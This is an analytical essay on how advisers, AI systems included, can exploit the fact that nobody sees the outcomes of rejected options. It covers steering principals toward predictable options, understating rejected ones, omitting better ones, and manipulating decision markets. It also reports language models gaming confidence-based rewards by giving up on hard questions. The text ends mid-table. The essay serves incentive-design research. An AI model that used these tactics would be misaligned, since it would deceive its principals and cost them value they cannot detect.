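# How a capable adviser could exploit the unobservability of counterfactual outcomes

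## What gets checked when advice is followed

Someone who follows a piece of advice finds out how the option they took turned out, but not how the other options would have. A company that builds a solar farm on a consultant's recommendation will know within some years whether it makes money, but nobody will ever know whether a wind farm would have made more. So people who judge advisers by results are checking only part of what the advisers told them, and often the smaller part. An adviser that understands this, whether a human expert or an AI system, could appear excellent while giving poor advice for years.

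The adviser is whoever recommends an option and says what the options would lead to. The principal is whoever receives the advice and chooses. The followed option is the one the principal takes. A rejected option is one the principal knew about but did not take, and an omitted option is one the adviser knew about but never mentioned.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, use the solar and wind case and write the adviser's forecasts as a table with one row per option. The solar row gives a two-thirds chance of profit and the wind row a two-fifths chance. A principal who believes the table invests in solar and then sees an outcome only for that row. Unlike a weather forecaster, who predicts a single future, the adviser predicts one for each option, and the principal's choice determines which one is observed.

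Each of the other rows has a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if the principal had taken that option. Statisticians have long had to deal with these, because the effect of a medicine or a school programme is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the difficulty its usual name, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person or thing, so nobody can observe the effect. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test. Nobody can observe the score she would have had after a year of the standard programme.

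Holland described two ways to learn about counterfactual outcomes even though nobody can observe them. One is to assume that things stay the same over time, as when someone flicks a light switch on and off and assumes the room would have stayed dark if they had left the switch alone. The other is to set aside the individual case and compare the average outcomes of people in a large population who got the treatment and people who didn't. Both depend on assumptions that nobody can test directly, and they suit some kinds of advice far better than others. A bank that takes advice on thousands of similar loans can compare averages, but a company choosing its one big investment of the decade is in the same position as the fourth grader, with only one outcome to observe.

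### Three projects

A small example with made-up numbers makes it possible to see what the principal in such a case cannot. Suppose the principal has money for one project, and the true prospects are these:

| Project | What it pays | Expected value | Loss in expected value from taking A instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 for certain | 60 | none |
| B | 100 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | 80 | 20 |
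| C | 100 with probability 0.95, otherwise 0 | 95 | 35 |

The expected value is the average payment over many imagined repetitions, so for B it is 0.8 times 100, or 80. The principal knows about A and B but has not thought of C, while the adviser knows about all three. The adviser recommends A and forecasts a payment of 60. The principal takes A and receives 60.

The adviser's record contains its past recommendations and forecasts, and the observed outcomes of the options the principal chose on its advice. The adviser is perfect on this record because it forecast 60 and the outcome was 60. Yet the principal's expected value is 20 lower than it would have been with B, and 35 lower than with C.

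That loss is called regret, the expected value of the best available option minus the expected value of the followed option. The term comes from the study of repeated choices, and in particular from the "multi-armed bandit", an imaginary slot machine with several arms that pay out at different unknown rates. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) describes regret as the amount a player loses by not playing the best arm at each step. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that a bandit player sees only the payment from the arm just pulled, whereas in the easier "full-feedback" problem the player sees afterwards what every arm would have paid. The principal likewise sees only the outcome of the followed option, but usually can't try another option next time, as a bandit player can.

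Regret concerns expected values, so luck does not affect it. A principal who takes B when C is available has a regret of 15 whether B pays 100 or nothing. This makes regret harder to see than one might think. Suppose the principal took A and then learned that B would have paid nothing. B fails one time in five and was still the better bet, but the principal would naturally conclude that A had been the right choice. To work out regret, the principal needs the odds on every option, and seeing one outcome of a rejected option would not supply them.

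After taking A, the principal can check only the adviser's forecast for A. If the adviser said that B had a 0.8 chance of success, or a 0.5 chance, or almost no chance, there is no outcome to check that claim against. The record doesn't mention C at all, because the adviser never brought it up. Only someone who already knows B's true odds can see the regret of 20 against B, and seeing the regret of 35 also requires knowing that C exists.

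Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, puts the point flatly: nobody can infer regret from empirical observations. His own case is a government and an opposition. The government's decisions have consequences that the public can see, and the opposition proposes alternatives that nobody carries out. He finds that the most useful thing the public can ask for is forecasts about the action actually taken, since those are the claims that an outcome can test. (He adds in a footnote that astute politicians frequently prefer to talk about the consequences nobody will observe.)

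### How to score a forecast

Checking a forecast of 60 against a payment of 60 is easy. But most forecasts are about uncertain events, so a single outcome proves little. If the adviser gives B a 0.8 chance of paying and B pays nothing, the adviser may still have been right. Checking such forecasts means adding up the results of many of them using a scoring rule, a formula that rewards each forecast according to the outcome that occurs.

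The best-known one comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters under a badly designed system would end up "playing the system", announcing whatever was likely to score well instead of what they expected to happen. He wanted a method of checking that gave them no reason to. His answer was the quadratic score. For an event that either happens or does not, let p be the probability the forecaster states, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty is

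(p − y)²

An adviser that gives B a 0.8 chance of success receives a penalty of 0.04 if B succeeds and 0.64 if B fails. Putting a minus sign in front turns the penalty into a reward. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that both conventions are in use, but the choice makes no substantive difference.

Brier tried the formula on ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. His version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so scores run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart and gave a 0.3 probability of rain every time would have scored 0.42. The real forecasts scored 0.19, so they showed some skill.

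The quadratic score does what Brier wanted because it is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition: a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The second condition matters because a rule can be proper without giving forecasters a reason to be honest. As Chen and colleagues observe, paying an expert five dollars whatever happens is a proper scoring rule, because honesty earns as much as any other report.

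Project B shows why the quadratic score is strictly proper. If the true chance of success is q and the adviser reports p, the expected penalty works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

When q is 0.8, an honest report receives an average penalty of 0.16. The average penalty is 0.17 for a report of 0.9, 0.20 for a report of 1, and 0.25 for a report of 0.5. Reporting anything other than q increases the first term. The second term depends only on the project and is zero for a sure thing like A.

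The same idea works for amounts of money if the penalty is chosen with care. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that when the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the best single number to report is the mean. The honest forecasts for A, B and C are then 60, 80 and 95. If the principal used the absolute difference instead, the best report would be the median. For B the median is 100, which has an expected penalty of 20, against 32 for a forecast of 80. An adviser that knew B's odds perfectly would then do best to forecast 100, and the principal, reading that as an average, would think B better than it is. From here on, the penalty is the squared difference.

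A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy provided the forecast cannot affect what anyone observes. Meteorologists could take this condition for granted, since predicting rain neither causes it nor stops people from observing the weather. But saying that project B is poor may well stop the principal from choosing B, and then there is no outcome to score. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes the breakdown as mechanical, because if the principal always follows the advice and sees only the chosen option's outcome, the advice determines which outcome the adviser is scored on. Chen and colleagues conclude that experts have no incentive to be accurate about actions that nobody ever tests.

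### Advisers that leave the same record

There are at least three reasons an adviser might recommend A when B and C are both better, and each calls for a different response.

The adviser may want a good score for its forecasts, regardless of which project goes ahead. Project A suits this aim because its forecast cannot be wrong. Chen and colleagues assume experts of this kind, who have no preferences over the actions themselves.

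The adviser may want A, perhaps because it earns a commission on A or because A serves a larger purpose it has not disclosed. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier studies experts like this, who would shade their forecasts to move the decision in their favour. An adviser with its own aim may use a good score to further that aim, or sacrifice a good score to achieve it.

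The adviser may instead be sincere but mistaken. It wants the best for the principal, but believes that B succeeds half the time and C four times in ten. On those beliefs, B is worth 50 and C is worth 40, so A is the best choice and C is hardly worth the principal's time.

Suppose all three advisers tell the principal that B has an even chance, say nothing about C, recommend A and forecast 60. The principal takes A and gets 60, so the three records are identical, and the principal loses the same amount in each case. Changing the scoring rule might reform the score-seeking adviser, but it would not help the mistaken one, which needs better information about B and C. The adviser with an aim of its own might accept the lower score and keep giving the same advice. A principal who cannot tell which adviser it has does not know which problem to fix.

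A longer record can help, since an adviser on commission will eventually have to defend A when A is a bad risk. But it may not, and Babichenko constructs a case in which the same pattern of results fits two opposite accounts of who knew more. A more capable adviser makes the problem worse in one respect, because the more the adviser knows that the principal does not, the more options there are like C.

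An adviser can exploit this in three ways. It can recommend an option that makes its record look good, such as A, because its forecast of 60 is sure to come true. It can understate the value of the rejected option, telling the principal that B succeeds half the time, so that B looks worth 50 and the principal turns it down and never learns that the claim was false. It can also omit a better option, C, without saying anything false.

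## Recommending the option that is easiest to predict

Suppose the principal pays the adviser by squared error, and the adviser cares only about the payment. Whichever project goes ahead, the adviser will forecast it honestly. But the expected penalty for an honest forecast differs from project to project:

| Project | Expected value (and honest forecast) | Expected penalty for the honest forecast |
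|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 1,600 |
| C | 95 | 475 |

For B, a forecast of 80 is off by 20 when the project succeeds and by 80 when it fails. Weighting the squared errors by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 1,600. The same calculation gives 475 for C and 0 for A, where a forecast of 60 is always exact. So the adviser does best when the principal chooses A, which is the worst project for the principal.

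The earlier formula for the expected penalty, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), explains why. Honesty removes the first term, but the adviser can reduce the second only by getting the principal to choose a different project. When the adviser predicts an amount of money rather than a probability, the second term becomes the variance, the average squared distance of the payments from their mean.

Adding the same amount to both of B's possible payments doesn't change their variance. If B paid 1,100 for success and 1,000 for failure, instead of 100 and nothing, the principal would lose 1,020 in expected value by taking A, but the expected penalties would still be 1,600 for B and zero for A. Improving B can even give the adviser more reason to avoid it. If success paid 1,000 and failure still paid nothing, B's expected value would rise to 800, but its expected penalty would rise to 160,000.

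Subtracting the second term would stop penalizing the adviser for recommending an uncertain project, but the principal doesn't know q. It could subtract p(1 − p) instead, using the adviser's own figure, but then honest reporting would no longer minimize the adviser's expected penalty. If B either succeeds or fails and q is 0.8, an honest report has an expected penalty of zero after the subtraction, while a report of 0.65 has an expected penalty of −0.045. The adviser would therefore gain by making B look more uncertain than it is.

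### Othman and Sandholm's example

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, worked out the problem for a principal who asks about every option and then takes the one with the best reported prospects. People had already proposed markets like this, in which traders bet on what would happen under each option, the principal takes the option with the best market odds, and the market cancels all bets on the others. Oesterheld and Conitzer write in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, as far as they know, Othman and Sandholm were the first to point out that such markets give traders bad incentives.

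Their example has two options, one with a 0.5 chance of success and the other with a 0.25 chance. The adviser knows both numbers and the principal knows neither. The scoring rule is logarithmic, so the adviser's score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. Like the quadratic score, this rule is strictly proper when the forecast cannot affect what anyone observes. With base-10 logarithms, and 1 added to keep the numbers positive, the adviser's choices look like this:

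| Reported chances | Option the principal takes | Adviser's expected score | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | First | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | Second | 0.756 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | Second | 0.65 | 0.25 |

If the adviser is honest, the principal takes the first option. The adviser has given success and failure a probability of 0.5 each, so it scores 1 + log(0.5), or about 0.70, whatever happens. If it understates the first option's chance of success as 0.2, the principal takes the second option, whose chance the adviser has truthfully reported as 0.25. The adviser then scores 1 + log(0.25) a quarter of the time and 1 + log(0.75) three quarters of the time, so its average score rises to 0.756 while the principal's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

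In the last row, a different lie has the same effect on the principal. The adviser describes the better option honestly but exaggerates the worse one until it looks more attractive. The principal then takes the worse option, and the outcome counts against the inflated forecast. Understating the better option carries no such penalty, because nobody will ever test the claim.

This is a case of steering, which means shaping reports so that the principal chooses a different option than they would have chosen given honest reports. The adviser has to lie here only because the principal compares the numbers. If the principal simply followed the adviser's recommendation, the adviser could recommend the second option and forecast it truthfully.

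### Why every deterministic choice has this problem

Othman and Sandholm's first theorem limits how far a better scoring formula could remove the temptation. It states that no deterministic decision rule has a strictly proper scoring rule. A decision rule is the principal's way of turning the adviser's reports into a choice, and it is deterministic if the same reports always lead to the same choice. A scoring rule is strictly proper here if the adviser expects to earn more from the honest table of forecasts, with its row for every option, than from any other table.

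An example with nine tables proves this. Suppose there are two options, and the adviser can report a 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 chance of success for each. That gives nine possible tables, and the principal must choose one option in response to each table. The principal must therefore choose one of the options, say the first, for at least five tables. The adviser can report only three different numbers for the first option, so at least two of those five tables give it the same number. These two tables, X and Y, lead to the same choice and contain the same forecast for the chosen option. They differ only in the forecast for the other option.

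If one adviser believes X and another believes Y, they still agree about the first option's chances, and submitting either table makes the principal take that option. They must therefore agree on how much X would earn on average, and on how much Y would. But X must earn more than Y for the first adviser to have a strict reason to be honest, and Y must earn more than X for the second, which is a contradiction. The argument works for any formula, including one that uses the whole table. It also works for more than two options, since the number of tables grows much faster than the number of options. With three options there are 27 tables, and the principal must choose the same option for at least nine of them.

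The theorem depends on the word "deterministic". A principal who sometimes picks an option at random can escape it, at a price.

This result alone is not very alarming, because X and Y lead to the same choice. A principal who receives the wrong one is misinformed about an option it wasn't going to take anyway. Othman and Sandholm therefore adopted a weaker standard, called quasi-strict. Honest reports must earn the adviser at least as much as any others, and it must earn strictly less if its reports lead the principal away from the best option or misstate that option's prospects. The adviser may say anything about rejected options, as long as the principal still chooses the best option and receives an accurate forecast for it.

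Some scoring rules meet this standard, but familiar ones such as the quadratic and logarithmic rules don't. Those two rules are symmetric, meaning that the names of the outcomes don't affect the score. An adviser that gave success a 0.8 chance and then saw success earns as much as one that gave failure a 0.8 chance and then saw failure. Othman and Sandholm show in Theorem 6 that no symmetric rule is quasi-strict for a principal who takes the option with the best reported prospects.

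Suppose one option succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and a symmetric rule scores the adviser only on the forecast and outcome of the option taken. If the adviser reports both probabilities honestly, the principal takes the better option, and the adviser earns the average score of an honest forecast of 0.8. If it instead reports 0.1 for the better option and 0.2 for the worse, the principal takes the worse one, and the adviser earns the average score of an honest forecast of 0.2. A 0.2 chance of success is a 0.8 chance of failure, and a symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so the two average scores are equal. The adviser therefore loses nothing by sending the principal to the worse option, but the quasi-strict standard requires that it lose something.

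If the worse option succeeds only one time in ten, the adviser can expect a better score by recommending it under either the quadratic or the logarithmic rule, because its 0.9 chance of failure makes its outcome easier to predict than that of the better option, which has a 0.8 chance of success.

The proof also shows that, for a rule to work, the average score of an honest forecast must rise steadily with the option's chance of success. Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, it falls until the chance reaches one half and then rises. Symmetric strictly proper rules all give higher expected scores when the odds are more extreme. Hudson (2024) writes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this is true of all strictly proper rules, but adding a large enough bonus for success to the quadratic rule makes the average score rise over the whole range from zero to one, and the rule remains strictly proper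 in the ordinary sense. No fixed bonus does the same for the logarithmic rule, because its average score falls too steeply when the chance of success is close to zero.

There is little reason to use a symmetric rule when a decision has two possible outcomes, since the principal only has to say which one counts as success. But most decisions have many possible outcomes, and Hudson points out that a symmetric rule spares the principal from stating preferences over all of them. Hudson regards stating such preferences as a famously difficult part of making AI systems do what people want.

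### When there are many possible outcomes

Oesterheld and Conitzer allow any number of outcomes, rather than the two in Othman and Sandholm's work. Their principal also asks the adviser for less, only a recommended option and a forecast of what will happen under it. The principal always follows the recommendation.

Suppose this principal rewards the adviser using the Brier score. If P is the probability the adviser gave to the outcome that occurred, the reward is 2P minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. This equals 1 minus the penalty Brier used for his rain forecasts. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best option has m equally likely outcomes, and another option is certain to lead to a bad outcome. An honest forecast for the bad option earns 2 − 1 = 1, the highest possible score. An honest forecast for the best option gives each outcome a probability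 of 1/m, so it earns 2/m − m × 1/m² = 1/m.

With two outcomes the adviser would earn 0.5 for the best option, and with ten it would earn 0.1. The bad option earns 1 in both cases. In this example the adviser makes a bad recommendation, but its forecast is honest and will come true.

The size of the penalty for good options depends partly on how finely the principal divides up the outcomes. For example, an investment might be certain to make a profit of one to ten million, with each whole number of millions equally likely. If the principal asks for a forecast of the exact number, recommending the investment earns the adviser 0.1, while recommending a certain loss would earn it 1. If the principal asks only whether there will be a profit, recommending the investment also earns 1, so the adviser no longer has a reason to avoid it, but the principal learns less from the forecast.

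### Rewarding accuracy and rewarding success

Rewarding an adviser for forecasts that match what happens biases it towards recommending predictable options. This bias disappears if the principal instead rewards the adviser for how well the principal does.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's simplest example of a sound payment scheme is to give the adviser a share of whatever the principal gains. If the adviser in the three-project case gets 1 per cent of what the chosen project pays, it can expect 0.60 from A, 0.80 from B and 0.95 from C. It now wants the principal to take C, and has a reason to mention it, since it earns nothing from an option the principal has never heard of. The principal only needs to observe the outcome of the option it follows. It doesn't need to know about C or calculate its regret, because the adviser compares the options.

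But an adviser who is paid only for success has no reason to forecast accurately. The share in C is worth the same whether the adviser forecasts 95 or 40, provided the principal still takes C. The scheme therefore doesn't help a principal who needs the forecast itself, perhaps to decide how much to borrow. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if a rule never gives the adviser a reason to recommend a worse option, the only thing it can strictly reward beyond the recommendation is an honest report of how good the recommended option is on average. Rewarding accuracy about anything else, such as how widely the results might vary, would again give the adviser a reason to favor options that are easy to predict.

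Experiments with language models have produced both kinds of failure. In these experiments, a model answers a question and states its confidence, and researchers train it to earn more reward. The answer corresponds to the option and the confidence to the forecast. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewarded only the accuracy of the stated confidence, using the Brier score in some runs and a logarithmic score in others. A small Qwen 2.5 model trained this way answered no more than about 3 in 10,000 questions correctly on any of the four question sets. When rewarded only for correct answers, the same model got 95 per cent of the easy questions in one mathematics set right. A wrong answer given with zero confidence earns a perfect score, just as Oesterheld and Conitzer's certain bad outcome does.

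Rewarding only correctness produced the opposite fault. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a larger Qwen model this way on questions that require combining facts from several passages. It answered 63 per cent of them correctly, but its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. When they added a Brier score to the reward, the error fell to 3 points and accuracy hardly changed, at 62 per cent.

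The experiments show that training on accuracy alone can produce a preference for predictable failure that nobody designed into the system. They don't test whether an adviser would exploit the fact that nobody sees the outcomes of the other options, because the researchers, unlike most principals, had an answer key and could check any answer the model might have given.

### From incentive to behaviour

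An incentive matters only if something makes the adviser respond to it. A human consultant may deliberately recommend safe projects because they make for a good record. It is less obvious why an AI system would do so, since most prediction systems learn from past data. A forecast about the past cannot change what happened, so such training does not directly reward steering.

Hudson suggests several ways it might happen anyway. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, taking into account how each forecast would affect the principal's choice. It might learn from past data to aim for good scores, and carry that aim into a setting where it knows it can influence events. Developers might also build powerful systems by some method other than the gradual adjustment that is now standard. Finally, if principals keep only the advisers with the best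 records, those that happen to favour predictable options will tend to survive, even if none of them understands why.

The selection route applies equally to people. Two honest consultants might differ only in temperament, with one preferring steady projects and the other preferring uncertain projects that are worth more. A principal who hires by forecast error will choose the first consultant, because steady projects are easier to predict.

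An adviser can steer outcomes without having a list of options to choose from. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies forecasts that influence the event they predict, such as an inflation forecast that makes people spend sooner and so raises prices. Suppose an event has a 0.6 chance of happening, and the forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way towards the forecast value. Under the quadratic score, Chan's formula shows that an unaudited forecaster gets the highest expected score by forecasting 0.65, which raises the true chance to about 0.61. If the event had started at 0.4, the best forecast would have been 0.35. In both cases, the forecaster gains by making the outcome more certain.

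*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes the same possibility for a video platform that wants to predict what people will watch. The platform can learn its users' habits, or it can make those habits easier to predict. It might reward people for posting similar videos every time, so that each video's audience becomes more regular. Both methods reduce the platform's prediction errors, and no one could tell from the error figures alone which one it had used.

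### When the bias does no harm

Sometimes the predictable option is also the better one. If A were not available, an adviser scored by squared error would recommend C over B, because C's expected penalty is 475 and B's is 1,600. C is also the better project, so the principal would lose nothing even though the adviser chose it for its predictability rather than its value.

With two outcomes and a symmetric scoring rule such as the logarithmic one, the adviser has no reason to steer unless some other option is more certain to fail than the best option is to succeed. A patient choosing between treatments that work 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time can rely on the adviser, because the best treatment is also the most predictable. But if a fund is choosing between long shots with chances of 10, 5 and 1 per cent, the adviser gets the highest expected score by recommending the one that almost never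 works. Othman and Sandholm's example is the worst case in this respect, because the best option has a chance of exactly one half, and any other chance is easier to predict.

Tan and colleagues found some support for this pattern. In one set of runs, they gave the model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted twice the squared error of its stated confidence. Under that reward, a deliberate wrong answer with zero confidence scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below one half. The model should therefore give up on hard questions and keep trying on easy ones. The results roughly matched this prediction on a set of questions from which the researchers had removed some of the source passages. The model answered 53 per cent of the easy questions and 10 per cent of the hard ones correctly, compared with 63 and 21 per cent when it was rewarded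 only for correct answers.

The pattern was inconsistent, though. On one mathematics set the same reward made the model give up on nearly every problem, and on another it made almost no difference. Tan and colleagues leave it to future work to determine exactly when this happens.

A principal who dislikes risk also loses less from the bias. Someone who needs 50 by the end of the month to pay a debt may sensibly prefer A, which is certain to pay 60, to B, which has a one-in-five chance of paying nothing. But the adviser's aversion to risk goes further than any sensible person's, since it would choose a certain 60, or even a certain zero, over the project that pays either 1,000 or 1,100.

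The harm depends on how much influence the adviser has. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's power over its users as the largest average change it could cause in them, and prove that this power limits how much the firm can gain by steering users instead of simply learning about them. The same reasoning suggests that an adviser has little to gain from steering a principal who treats it as one source of advice among many, and much more to gain from steering one who follows its every recommendation.

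## Making the rejected option look worse

An adviser that wants the principal to take A has to deal with B, which the principal also knows about. Honest forecasts of 60 for A and 80 for B would send the principal to B. The adviser can prevent this by overstating A or by understating B:

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Project the principal takes | What it pays | Error on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
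| 60 (honest) | 80 (honest) | B | 100 or 0 | 20 or 80 |
| 85 | 80 | A | 60 | 25 |
| 60 | 50 | A | 60 | 0 |

If the adviser says that A is worth 85, the principal takes A, receives 60 and sees that the forecast was 25 too high. A always yields the same amount, so the adviser can't blame bad luck. If the adviser instead says that B is worth 50, the principal still takes A, but the forecast for A is right and the principal has no outcome to compare with the forecast for B. The principal loses 20 in expected value either way.

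The same asymmetry exists for any pair of options. B is worth 20 more than A, so to make A look better the adviser has to shift the comparison by a little over 20, which it can divide between the two forecasts however it likes. Adding x to the forecast for A raises the adviser's expected squared error by x², while lowering the forecast for B adds nothing to it, because the outcome of a rejected option is never observed. An adviser that cares about its record will therefore make the whole shift by lowering the forecast for B.

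If the principal takes B despite the lie, the forecast of 50 can be checked against the outcome. B pays either 100 or nothing, so the forecast is off by 50 in both cases, and the squared error is 2,500 instead of the 1,600 that an honest adviser could expect. But the adviser doesn't need to be very persuasive to benefit from lying. If honest forecasts would certainly lead the principal to choose B, an adviser that cares only about its score does better on average by lying whenever its chance of being believed is above 36 per cent. Even if the principal doesn't believe the lie, one result won't expose it, because the honest forecast of 80 would have missed by even more if B had paid nothing.

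The principal's own knowledge of the rejected option limits how far the adviser can understate it. Suppose the principal has seen enough projects like B to be sure that it is worth at least 70. If the adviser then forecast 50, it would only lose credibility. The lowest forecast it can get away with is 70, so it must claim slightly more than 70 for A, which leaves a visible error of just over 10. If the principal knows that B is worth 80, understating its value is useless, and the adviser has to overstate A by the full 20 or give up.

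### Solar and wind in a decision market

In a decision market, an adviser can have a reason to make an option look worse even if it doesn't care which option is easiest to predict. The market starts with a forecast for every option, and advisers take turns changing these forecasts. After the principal chooses an option, the market pays each adviser only for how much it improved on the previous forecast for that option.

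Chen and colleagues return to solar and wind to show what can go wrong. This time the market and the adviser disagree about solar:

| | Chance of profit according to the market | Chance of profit according to the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The adviser reports last and believes the market's forecast for solar is far too high. If it reports this honestly, the company compares 1/3 for solar with 2/5 for wind and builds the wind farm. This saves the company from a bad investment, but the adviser earns nothing, because the market now pays only for improvements to the wind forecast, which was already right.

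Suppose the adviser reports its true belief about solar but claims that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then builds the solar farm. Under the quadratic score, the adviser receives 2/3 if solar makes a loss and pays 2/3 if it makes a profit. It thinks a loss is twice as likely as a profit, so it expects to earn

2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9

The company's chance of a profit has fallen from 2/5 to 1/3, and the adviser makes the most money when the project it steered the company into fails.

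The 2/9 comes from a simple formula. If the market gives an option a chance m and the true chance is q, an adviser that corrects the forecast can expect to earn 2(q − m)² if the principal takes that option. The market was wrong about solar by 1/3, which gives 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9. The formula doesn't depend on whether the option is good, so the adviser wants the principal to take whichever option the market has misjudged most.

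Making the rejected option look worse can work against the bias towards predictable options. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a project manager choosing between two software developers. The market puts the weaker developer's chance of finishing on time at 60 per cent and the stronger one's at 80. An adviser believes the true figures are 70 and 80. The stronger developer is the better and more predictable choice, but the adviser earns nothing if the manager hires him, because the market's forecast for him is already correct. If the adviser pretends that the stronger developer is incompetent and pushes his forecast below 70 per cent, the manager hires the weaker one, and the adviser is paid for correcting the weaker one's forecast from 60 to 70.

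In the solar case the adviser was the last to report. If others could report afterwards, an extreme lie would be risky. Someone who knew the truth about wind could raise its forecast from zero back to 2/5, which would make the company choose wind. They would expect to earn 2 × (2/5)², or 0.32, and the liar would expect to lose the same amount. The best lie about a rejected option is therefore usually a modest one. Here, a forecast of 0.33 is just low enough to get the solar farm built, and correcting it would earn a rival only about 0.01.

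### Exaggerating a poor option

Othman and Sandholm also describe the reverse case, in which a trader in a decision market gains by overstating a poor option's chances. In the example of the two developers, this can happen if the market initially gives the weaker one a 40 per cent chance instead of 60. The adviser still believes the true figure is 70 per cent, but it announces 81, and the manager hires him over the stronger developer, who is at 80.

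The adviser's forecast is 11 points too high, but the market's was 30 points too low, so the adviser has still made the market more accurate. The adviser can expect to earn 2 × (0.30² − 0.11²), or about 0.156, whereas honest forecasts would have got the stronger developer hired and earned it nothing. In the original version, with the market at 60 per cent, the same exaggeration would lose money, because 81 is further from the truth than 60. Exaggeration is profitable only if the market has underrated the poor option by more than the adviser needs to overrate it.

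Disparaging the stronger developer would have earned the adviser 0.18, since it could then have reported the weaker one's chances honestly. Exaggerating those chances earns it 0.024 less because the manager will find out whether the weaker developer finishes on time. One project proves little, but if the adviser keeps saying 81 per cent about developers who finish on time in 70 per cent of cases, the discrepancy will eventually become clear. By contrast, as long as nobody hires the stronger developers, no result will contradict the adviser's claims that they are incompetent, however often it makes them.

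### Why the principal can't just penalise the claim

A principal that always takes the option with the best reported prospects cannot prevent this by making the score depend on what the adviser says about rejected options. By Othman and Sandholm's Theorem 4, any such score gives some adviser a reason to lie.

Suppose the principal in the three-project case suspects that the adviser is deliberately understating B's value, and deducts points whenever the forecast for a rejected project is below 55. A dishonest adviser can avoid the deduction by saying 56 instead of 50, and the principal still takes A. But an adviser that sincerely and mistakenly believes B is worth 50 now has a reason to say 55. Because the principal never observes an outcome for B, it can reward or punish only the forecast itself, and any forecast it punishes may be sincere.

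A cleverer formula might leave the average reward unchanged. Suppose the followed option has a 0.8 chance of success and the adviser reports this accurately. If the adviser also rates the rejected option above 0.5, the principal adds a small side bet in which the adviser gains 0.1 if the followed option succeeds and loses 0.4 if it fails. The bet is worth nothing on average, so it gives the adviser no reason to lie about the rejected option. The principal keeps the bet fair for other forecasts by setting the odds to match the chance the adviser reports.

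But that means the adviser sets the odds. If it reports 0.75, a fair bet has it gain 0.1 for a success and lose only 0.3 for a failure. Since the true chance is 0.8, the bet is now worth 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.02, on average. Under the quadratic score, reporting 0.75 instead of 0.8 lowers its average score by only 0.005. Trying to use the report about the rejected option has therefore given the adviser a new reason to lie about the followed one. Any score that varies smoothly with the forecast has the same weakness.

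Choosing partly at random doesn't help unless every option has a chance of being chosen. A principal who tosses a coin between two of three options still learns nothing about how the third would have turned out. Theorem 2 of *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* proves that no market can strictly reward honesty about every option if the principal's rule ever gives one of them no chance.

### Excuses and warnings

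After the recommended option fails, an adviser can also claim that the rejected one would have been worse. Sometimes this is true. Suppose two projects succeed or fail independently, one with a 0.8 chance of success and the other with a 0.5 chance. If an honest adviser recommends the first and it fails, there is a 0.5 chance that the second would have failed too. If a dishonest adviser recommends the second and it fails, the chance that the first would have failed too is only 0.2. Both advisers can offer the same excuse, and the principal can't tell which of them is right more often.

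A principal that forgives every failure because the rejected option would supposedly have been worse has stopped checking even the outcomes it can see. Fixing a scoring rule in advance at least keeps excuses from changing the score. Written forecasts also help a little, since an adviser that gave the rejected project a 0.7 chance of success can't easily call it hopeless later. But an adviser that disparaged the project from the start can make the same excuse and sound consistent.

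Warnings work in a similar way when the rejected option is to do nothing. Suppose a firm has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, which is an expected loss of 10. A precaution that would remove the risk costs 30, so the firm should not buy it. An adviser who wants to sell the precaution says the chance is 20 per cent, which would make the expected loss 200. The firm buys it, no disaster happens, and the firm's records don't show the regret of 20, which is the price of 30 minus the expected loss of 10.

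Claiming a 20 per cent chance of disaster is fairly safe for the adviser, even if the firm ignores the warning. There will probably be no disaster, but that barely counts against the adviser, because a true 20 per cent risk would also lead to no disaster four times out of five. In the rare case where disaster strikes, the adviser looks far-sighted. An honest warning that prevents a disaster looks the same afterwards as a needless one, so a principal that dismisses every adviser whose predicted disasters never arrive will also dismiss those who prevented them.

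### Repairs and treatments that nobody needed

Most people have been in the firm's position at a garage or a doctor's surgery. Economists call such services credence goods. The seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often can't judge this even afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a customer with either a minor problem, which a cheap treatment will fix, or a major one, which needs an expensive treatment. The expensive treatment fixes both:

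| | Customer has the minor problem | Customer has the major problem |
|---|---|---|
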